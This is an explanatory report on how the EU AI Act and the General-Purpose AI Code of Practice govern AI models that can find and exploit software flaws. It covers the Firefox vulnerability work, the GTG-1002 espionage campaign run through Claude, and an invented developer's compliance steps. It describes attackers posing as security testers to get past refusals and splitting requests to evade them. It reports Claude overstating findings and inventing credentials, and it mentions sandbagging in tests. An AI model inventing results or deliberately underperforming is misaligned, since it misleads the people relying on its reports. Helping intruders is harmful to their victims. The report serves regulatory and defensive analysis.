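# Governance of dual-use cyber capabilities in AI models under the EU AI Act and developers' safety frameworks

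## What makes AI hacking ability a dual-use problem?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read and write computer code, and the best of them now find mistakes that programmers overlooked for years. Some of these mistakes are vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. The ability to find vulnerabilities is dual-use because it helps defenders, such as a company repairing its own product, as well as criminals looking for a way to break in.

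Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, wrote that it had not explicitly trained its model Claude Mythos Preview to exploit software. It said the ability came with general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This is a company's account of its own product, but it is plausible because exploiting and repairing software both depend on understanding the same code. If this account is right, nobody can easily remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. A regulator may then have to decide whether to accept a model that can certainly hack, and whether a test of ability alone is enough evidence for that decision.

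### One flaw, two users

In early 2026 Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, search for vulnerabilities in the open-source web browser Firefox. After twenty minutes the model reported a serious memory flaw. Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in all, and Mozilla released most of the fixes in Firefox 148.

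An attacker would have started with the same public code and the same request to search it. Attackers also want a small test case that triggers the flaw, as Mozilla's engineers did with each report, because it proves the flaw is real. The difference comes afterwards, when the defender asks for a fix and tells the software's maker, while the attacker keeps the flaw secret and asks for an exploit.

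Someone who asks a model for an exploit is not necessarily an attacker. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write browser exploits to find the upper limit of what it could do. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits, which worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders, but doubted that the gap would last. In a later internal test on other software, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

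*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how gradually a harmless request turns into an attack. The mildest example asks a model to scan a private codebase for syntax errors. The next asks it to scan for common security flaws, which helps an attacker a little and a defender a good deal. Another repeats that sentence word for word and adds a request to write an exploit for any flaws found. Only the last, which starts with the same sentence, asks the model to find targets and run the exploit against them. A security tester working under contract could have good reason to send any of these except the last.

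Asking users what they intend does not help much, since attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security-testing firm Irregular, gave three leading models two requests that had different introductions but asked for the same actions. All three models refused one and carried out the other. The researchers prefer to judge a request by its technical content, weighing how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow and how much expertise the answer supplies against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such things. They present this as structured expert judgement rather than measurement, and they concede that an attacker can split an operation into small requests that each look innocent. A developer that refused everything an attacker might want would also refuse a large part of ordinary security work.

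### Two things that sound similar

EU export-control law uses "dual use" in a different sense, for goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Under Regulation (EU) 2021/821, exporters need authorisation before they send listed items out of the EU. These rules don't separate a hospital's security team from a ransomware gang, since both are civilian and both may be inside the EU. The export list includes some intrusion and surveillance tools, so the regulation can overlap with the EU AI Act, but the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, whether or not anyone exports them.

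The second confusion is between a model's ability to attack and its own protection against attack. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models have separate duties to deal with the risks those models create and to secure the models themselves. Weak security can undo work to prevent misuse, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers produced by training) can run it on other machines, outside the developer's monitoring, and try to remove its refusals.

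### Where AI enters an attack

A break-in usually has several stages. Attackers study the target and prepare their tools, then gain a first foothold. They then try to keep their access, widen their permissions and move to other machines on the network, until they reach the data they want to steal or the systems they want to damage. Security teams describe these stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 headings.

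*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used that catalogue to sort the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the accounts had used Claude to prepare attacks, with about 69% developing attack capabilities, mostly malware, and about 65% disguising files or code. Only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after a break-in, and these accounts had the highest average risk scores. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

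These figures show where attackers asked for help, not necessarily where AI saved them time. They cover only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew enough about to classify, and Anthropic devised the scoring method itself. The analysts acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The data do support looking beyond exploits, since much of the assistance went into other work.

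### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of misuse involved almost every stage of an attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected an operation in mid-September 2025 by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators exploited the ambiguity of dual-use work by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing.

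Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. Anthropic's shorter post under the same title estimated four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, one to four hours of work by Claude needed two to ten minutes of human review. The company banned the accounts over ten days, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its detection systems.

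Outside researchers had trouble checking any of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let others recognise the attack. Anthropic said it had shared indicators privately. Beaumont also said the techniques were off-the-shelf ones that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for disclosing the campaign but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools would have done as well. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement a "marketing stunt". A day after publication, Anthropic also had to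 correct its short post, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, that this was the hardest part of the whole system, and that the operation was "not fully automatic". The 80 to 90% figure is therefore a share of the work done during the attacks, and leaves out the work of building the framework. Klein still thought that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without the AI. On this evidence, it is reasonably well established that the intrusions happened and that they were heavily automated under human supervision. How much the attackers gained over conventional tools is still an estimate by Anthropic, whose product they used.

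Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose those cases as the most notable it had seen, so they show that the method has spread but not how common it is.

### The same ability at Mozilla

Defenders have better-documented results. In April 2026, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Across all its releases that month, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview accounts for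 only part of the increase, since outsiders reported 41 of the bugs and other models and older methods found some of the rest. One flaw found during this work was 20 years old.

Mozilla published a sample of the underlying bug reports, so other engineers can judge the quality of the findings, which Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 did not allow. Mozilla also says that a single high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection, and that it generally does not build exploits to find out which bugs an attacker could use. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that "an elite human researcher" could have found every bug it had seen, so the gain was in speed and volume.

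More than 100 people also contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla had to build a system for sorting, checking and tracking what the models produced. A small volunteer project could receive the same list of flaws and have nobody to fix them. Repairs also create a risk, because a description of a repaired flaw is a guide to attacking anyone who has not installed the fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, largely for this reason.

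### Capability, propensity, safeguards and uplift

Four terms help distinguish these cases. A capability is what a model can do when it tries, such as the two exploits that Opus 4.6 produced for Firefox. The testers made several hundred attempts to get that result, and with only a dozen they might well have seen no success.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that did not work. The operators had not asked for this, and having to check the results slowed them down.

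Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from being misused. For example, Anthropic automatically blocks requests to its most capable models for ransomware development, and runs a verification programme that lets defenders keep using its models for riskier dual-use work.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with other available tools. Klein's reference to a ten-person team is a rough estimate of uplift. Easterly objected, in effect, that the public had a description of activity but no good measurement of uplift.

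A high value on one of these does not imply a high value on another. In the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Mythos and Fable models, which carry additional safeguards, but it can only report the misuse it detects. Even so, the pattern suggests that test scores alone are an unreliable way to rank models by danger, because access and safeguards also affect where harm occurs.

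### Who governs what

No single set of rules covers every step from an AI model to a break-in. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several EU laws that apply at different steps. Company policies and public testing bodies supplement these laws.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Role |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of AI models and systems | Binding. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyber misuse |
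| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Model providers that sign it | Voluntary. A way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and hardware products | Binding, and fully applicable by the end of 2027. Requires secure design and the handling of vulnerabilities |
| NIS2 Directive | Organisations in 18 critical sectors, such as energy and health | Binding through national law. Requires them to manage cyber risk |
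| Safety frameworks | The developer that writes one | The company's own commitments on dangerous capabilities |
| Government test institutes | Developers that give them access | Testing and advice, without the power to approve or ban a model |

A flaw in a widely used program can involve several laws at once. The AI Act applies to the provider of the model that found it, the Cyber Resilience Act to the company that sells the program, and NIS2 to a hospital that runs it. Test institutes supply evidence about the model. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on a network autonomously.

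The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the most capable models in the EU. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on the providers of these models since 2 August 2026, but its own testing capacity is limited. The Commission says most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. It plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, with cybersecurity as a compulsory part.

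## What does the EU AI Act require of a model that can hack?

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models. Providers are the companies that put models on the market under their own name. A provider may release a model that writes working exploits if it has assessed and reduced the danger and can show the European Commission how it did so. The Act sets no limit on how well a model may hack, and providers don't need the Commission's approval before a release. This applies wherever the provider has its headquarters. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

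### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The extra duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission also looks for at least 10²³ floating-point operations of training and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one calculation with decimal numbers, and the total measures how much computing was used to train the model.

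In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to such things as health, public security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

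The word "specific" matters for hacking because a risk that older models and free tools already create is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The definition therefore includes something like uplift. The comparison with the most advanced models suits hacking less well. As the best models improve, a model with a fixed level of hacking ability falls behind them, but it remains just as dangerous to a hospital with unpatched computers.

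Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The article also lets the Commission decide that a model belongs to the class, with or without an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts.

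A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, in operations, as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, and the presumption applies.

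Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Notice can come before training is complete because developers allocate computing power well in advance (Recital 112). The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The model's poor results in hacking tests would not be enough to show this, because systemic risk also includes other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk once it finds out. The Commission must also publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk.

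The Act refers to hacking in Recital 110 rather than in these articles. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of the Act but impose no duties. Recital 110 lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among the risks that need attention, including the discovery, exploitation and operational use of vulnerabilities. It does not distinguish defensive from offensive discovery. It also lists influences on systemic risk besides capability, including the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it and whether its guardrails can be removed. The recital therefore gives the Commission a basis for asking about access and safeguards as well as test scores.

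### Training compute as a stand-in for hacking ability

A compute threshold is practical for a regulator because developers know their training compute early, nobody has to agree on a hacking test first, and a developer cannot lower the figure by testing its model half-heartedly. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with general progress, then compute, as a rough measure of that progress, should catch many of the models that can hack. But Recital 111 sets a higher standard than a rough measure, stating that thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them.

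By that standard, the 10²⁵ threshold is a weak measure of cyber ability. It shows only whether a model is above or below it. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are both above it, for example, it doesn't reflect the large difference in how well they write exploits. The threshold also doesn't account for training data, though a model trained on a lot of code will probably hack better than one trained on video with the same compute.

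Work done after training does not count either. The repeated attempts in the Firefox test and the framework behind the GTG-1002 campaign made Claude more effective without adding to its training compute. Two users of the same model can therefore present quite different risks.

The threshold will also become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, and models with that ability would no longer trigger the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. But a lower threshold would also cover models that are poor at hacking.

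The compute threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds. The criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output a model handles, and state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities. This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold misses small models, but somebody still has to notice such a model and collect evidence about it, most likely by testing what it can do. Compute cannot replace those tests, though it is a reasonable way to decide which providers must test their models thoroughly.

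### What the four duties mean for cyber

Article 55 gives providers of models in this class four duties. The first is to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. For cyber, this would mean measuring how far the model gets in finding and exploiting flaws, and whether users can get around its refusals through prompting. Recital 114 calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release, and allows internal or independent external testing.

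The Act does not specify a cyber test or a pass mark. One provider might give its model a dozen attempts at a task and another several hundred, and both might claim to follow the state of the art. Their results would not be comparable, and the provider that allowed fewer attempts would appear to have the safer model.

Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. This duty is much wider than testing because it covers risks from the model's development, release and use. In a cyber assessment, a provider would need to consider who might misuse the model, how much more it would help them than existing tools do, and what damage could follow across several countries. The provider could then reduce the risk through refusals, monitoring or restricting access to vetted defenders. The article doesn't prescribe any of these measures or set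 a limit on the remaining risk. The provider therefore makes the first decision about how to balance preventing misuse against serving security testers, and the Commission can challenge that decision.

The duty to report serious incidents is harder to apply to hacking than it looks. Providers must track them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. As Osborne Clarke's text shows, a serious incident is one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

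- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's network for a week, the disruption would be serious but perhaps not irreversible, so the infrastructure criterion might not apply. The incident would qualify on health grounds if a patient suffered serious harm because an operation was delayed. Espionage is less certain to qualify. Stealing personal data could involve a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, but stealing technical plans would qualify only if it counted as serious harm to property. An attack that defenders stopped in time would probably not qualify, although a regulator could learn a good deal from it about what the model can do in practice.

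Finally, providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Recital 115 mentions theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. For a model that hacks well, these security measures also protect the provider's safeguards against misuse.

Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

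### Where the duties stop

Some uses of AI for hacking fall outside the Act. Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A military hacking tool built on a commercial model can therefore be exempt. However, the exclusion covers "AI systems", meaning applications rather than the models inside them, and applies only if they have no other purpose. A company that sells the same model to an army and to banks still has the Article 55 duties. It is less clear whether a company has those duties for a model that it builds for an intelligence service and supplies to nobody else, though the Act as a whole does not apply to areas outside EU law.

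Article 2(6) of the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's experimental hacking model could qualify, but a commercial model would not be exempt just because some of its customers are researchers. Article 2(8) separately excludes testing before release, which bears on whether the Act applies when a model causes damage during a test.

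Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model presents systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also fulfil all four duties of Article 55, even if the weights are open. This is difficult after release, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The provider cannot monitor copies on other people's machines, ban the users or retrieve the copies through a recall. Protecting the weights from theft also achieves little once they are public.

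A user can also retrain a downloaded copy to remove its refusals. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify or fine-tune a model become providers only in exceptional cases, so that user will usually have no provider duties under the Act. The Act's protection against misuse of open-weight models therefore depends almost entirely on the assessment before release.

Article 111 gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came later, so the extension doesn't cover them. Models have become much better at hacking since August 2025, so the extension matters less for cyber risk than it otherwise would, but attackers can still use an older model that is capable enough for an attack.

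A model built only for hacking could fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models altogether. If a company trained one on program code and records of known vulnerabilities, and it could find flaws and write exploits but do little else, it might lack the "significant generality" that the Act requires. The Commission's guidelines treat models with a defined task, such as weather modelling, as likely to be out of scope. The Commission also could not designate such a model as posing systemic risk, since Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. The same gap exists in biology, where a model that designs proteins could be dangerous without being general.

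The guidelines could still cover some specialised hacking models, because they do not treat 10²³ operations as a strict cut-off or define "significant generality" precisely. The gap also seems smaller in practice. Anthropic's strongest hacking models are general ones, and a version fine-tuned for hacking would probably keep much of its generality. Still, a determined developer could build a narrow model, and its specialisation in hacking would both make it useful to criminals and exempt it from the Act's duties. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* found the Act's coverage of deliberate AI misuse uneven.

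### From an information request to a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers. Its mildest formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents the provider had to prepare and anything else it needs to judge compliance. In a cyber case, that could include the full test results, the number of attempts behind each score and the safeguards that were active during the tests. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq reported that the AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August.

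If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first showing that the provider's information is insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

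Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August, the Commission can request a model's weights and source code for an evaluation, along with the computers that host it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Providers must not impose constraints that seriously hamper an evaluation. This should let evaluators test a model's underlying cyber ability without the filters that ordinary customers meet, and then test the filters separately.

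Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. A provider may instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

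Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not with Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most for cyber. On a literal reading, the Commission must carry out its own evaluation before it can request better cyber safeguards, while withdrawing a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court might read the omission less strictly, because a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces beside Article 94 treats all these measures as ways of enforcing providers' obligations.

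The Commission can skip some of these steps if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning evidence that shows a breach at first sight. The Commission would have to identify a duty that the provider had failed to fulfil, for example by releasing the model without an adequate risk assessment, because a high score in a hacking test would not be a breach by itself.

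Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore fine a provider with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission must take account of commitments the provider has made, including those under a code of practice.

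The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company whose tests missed a dangerous ability could argue that it had not been negligent. The outcome would then depend largely on how hard the company had tried to draw out that ability, which the final test score does not show.

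### The AI Office's staff

The Commission needs staff to use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported two accounts of staffing from the days before the powers took effect. A Commission official counted 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had called for firm enforcement, said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Her figure is consistent with the official's if she meant the regulation and compliance team, but including the AI safety team would bring the total to 72.

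These figures don't show how many people can run a hacking evaluation, which takes different skills from reviewing a provider's documents. The Commission has proposed 38 posts on top of the 145, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In the meantime, outside experts may have to do much of the specialist testing. When appointing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best-qualified candidates, because working for the companies that make these models is a good way to learn how to test them.

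## How does the EU Code of Practice handle cyber offence, step by step?

The AI Act requires providers to test a model that can hack and to reduce the danger, but it doesn't specify how. The Code of Practice supplies many of the methods. Its Safety and Security chapter requires providers to start work while the model is still in training and continue until it leaves the market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), drafted by nine independent experts, contains ten commitments, each with detailed measures, and four appendices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

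### Who signed, and what signing proves

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same commitments on cyber offence as the other signatories but must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

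According to the chapter's opening page, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission could find that a company had broken Article 55 even if it had followed every measure.

Meta has not signed the Code. If it provides a systemic-risk model in the EU, it can show compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. It would have to explain to the Commission why its own tests, risk assessment, incident reporting and security are adequate. Meta could follow the Code's methods without signing, but it has not promised to meet the Code's deadlines or hand over random samples of test results. The AI Office would therefore have to use its legal powers to request such material.

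### The framework comes first

Suppose a company called Alder has signed the Code and is training a model called Heron. Both are imaginary, as are all the figures about them below. Heron is a general-purpose model that finds flaws in software and can often write exploits for them. On 1 March, Alder notifies the Commission that Heron will belong to the systemic-risk class. Alder plans to release the model on 1 June.

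Under the Code, Alder needs a Safety and Security Framework. Measure 1.1 says the company must approve it within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the release. The four-week limit comes first, on 29 March. Alder then has five business days under Measure 1.4 to let the AI Office see an unredacted copy.

The framework has to explain how Alder will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each level of danger, and who in the company is responsible. Alder must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest danger level its models have reached so far, which it can express as a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This forecast matters for cyber because safeguards take time to build, and models' ability to write exploits can improve quickly, as it did between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

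Under Measure 1.2, Alder tests Heron throughout its development. It might run a set of automated hacking tasks every time the training compute doubles. These lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's full scientific standards, but they may show that Alder needs to look more closely. Alder must still complete a full assessment before releasing Heron. Once the model is on the market, Measure 1.3 requires Alder to review its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident or a near miss.

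### Cyber offence and its scenarios

Alder must include cyber offence in its assessment, because it is one of four specified risks that Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to examine. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

Appendix 1.4 defines cyber offence as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", such as critical infrastructure. The definition includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved in offensive cyber operations", for instance through "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling".

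The definition implies a comparison with what attackers could do without the model, so it includes uplift. A model that helps a teenager deface one website would not qualify, because the attack is neither large nor sophisticated. A model can qualify without creating new kinds of attack if it lets unskilled criminals do what only experts could do before.

Automated vulnerability discovery also has defensive uses, and Mozilla used it to repair Firefox. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that many of the capabilities on its list are important for beneficial uses too, and that a model can have them without posing a systemic risk.

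If a model attacked a system without being told to, the risk would fit better under loss of control, which the Code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Alder has to assess that risk too, so it must consider such behaviour even when no criminal is involved.

Next, Alder writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. Measure 2.2 requires only that their number and level of detail be appropriate. Alder chooses three for Heron:

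- A small criminal gang uses Heron to break into hospitals that have not installed recent updates.
- A state-sponsored group connects Heron to its own software and attacks dozens of companies, much as GTG-1002 did with Claude.
- A thief copies Heron's weights and runs the model without safeguards.

This choice affects the later tests, because Alder must be at least as good at drawing out Heron's abilities as the attackers in its scenarios are. Leaving out the state-sponsored group would lower that standard.

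### How hard Alder has to test

Under Measure 3.2, tests can assess a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet) and effects. Alder could measure capability with a set of hacking tasks. To learn about propensity, it could give Heron a defensive job and see whether the model attacks anything outside the assignment. It could assess affordances by comparing Heron's performance with and without certain tools.

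To measure effects, Alder could ask 60 beginners to try the same attack on a test network and give Heron to half of them. If 12 of the 30 with Heron succeeded and 3 of the 30 without it did, Alder would have direct evidence that the model lowers the barrier to entry. But the Code mentions such uplift studies only as an example of a method. It also joins the four subjects with "and/or", so Alder could concentrate on capabilities. This is a weakness because the definition of cyber offence depends on how much attackers gain.

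The rules on elicitation are stricter. Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must minimise the risk of missing the model's abilities and guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse in a test. The appendix suggests adjusting the model's computing power and tools, fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts.

In testing, Alder must at least match both the elicitation abilities of the attackers in its scenarios and the way it expects customers to use Heron. If customers will connect the model to security software, for example, testers need an equivalent setup. Matching a state-sponsored group is harder, because Alder can only estimate from past cases how much effort such a group would make.

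Suppose Alder gives Heron 40 hacking tasks, each of which would take a typical expert about eight hours. The customer version solves 14, refusing several tasks and running out of time on others. Testers then use a version without the usual refusals, give it better tools and let it work longer, and it solves 23. Only this higher result comes close to what Appendix 3.2 requires. If Alder reported 14, the AI Office would learn more about Heron's refusals and time limits than about its ability to hack.

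Appendix 3 also requires the tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that Alder must exclude errors, such as testing Heron on tasks whose solutions were in its training data. External validity means that the results apply outside the laboratory, which would be doubtful if the test network had no defenders. Reproducibility means that other researchers can repeat the tests and get consistent results.

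The testers need suitable qualifications, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For a release on 1 June, the developer would need to start testing by early May, and starting that late would leave no time to fix any problems found.

### When outsiders need not test the model

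With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by qualified independent external evaluators in addition to Alder's own tests. These evaluators must not depend on Alder financially or be under its control.

The first applies if Alder cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It can then go ahead without an outside evaluation, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much this uncertainty should affect the decision.

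The second exception is for "similarly safe or safer" models. Suppose Alder has completed the whole process for Heron and wants to release a smaller version, Heron Mini. Alder can treat Heron as a safe reference model if it judged Heron's risks acceptable, the AI Office has received the report on Heron, and there is no other reason to doubt Heron's safety. Alder must also know enough about Heron, which the Code assumes is true when the reference model is the company's own.

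Heron Mini qualifies if it meets three conditions under Appendix 2.2:

- Alder foresees no materially different way in which the smaller model could cause the harm.
- Heron Mini scores no higher than Heron on all relevant light-weight benchmarks. The Code allows a negligible margin of error and minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk.
- Alder knows of no other difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

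*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the purpose with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. If the company shows that its largest model, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, those two need little extra work. This makes sense as long as size is the main difference. But a smaller model is usually cheaper to run, so a criminal might attack more targets with it for the same money. A benchmark that counts solved tasks would not show this, and Alder would have to notice it under the third condition.

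A company can also use a reference model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, even if that model never went through the process. This option is of little use for a model as capable as Heron, because Heron would score higher on hacking than the older models. The assessment is separate for each risk, so a model might qualify for the exception on biological weapons but still need an outside cyber evaluation.

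Heron could later lose its status as a safe reference model, for example if attackers found a reliable way around its safeguards. Alder would then have six months, which is a long time for a cyber risk, to find another reference model for Heron Mini or complete the steps it had skipped.

### Estimating the harm

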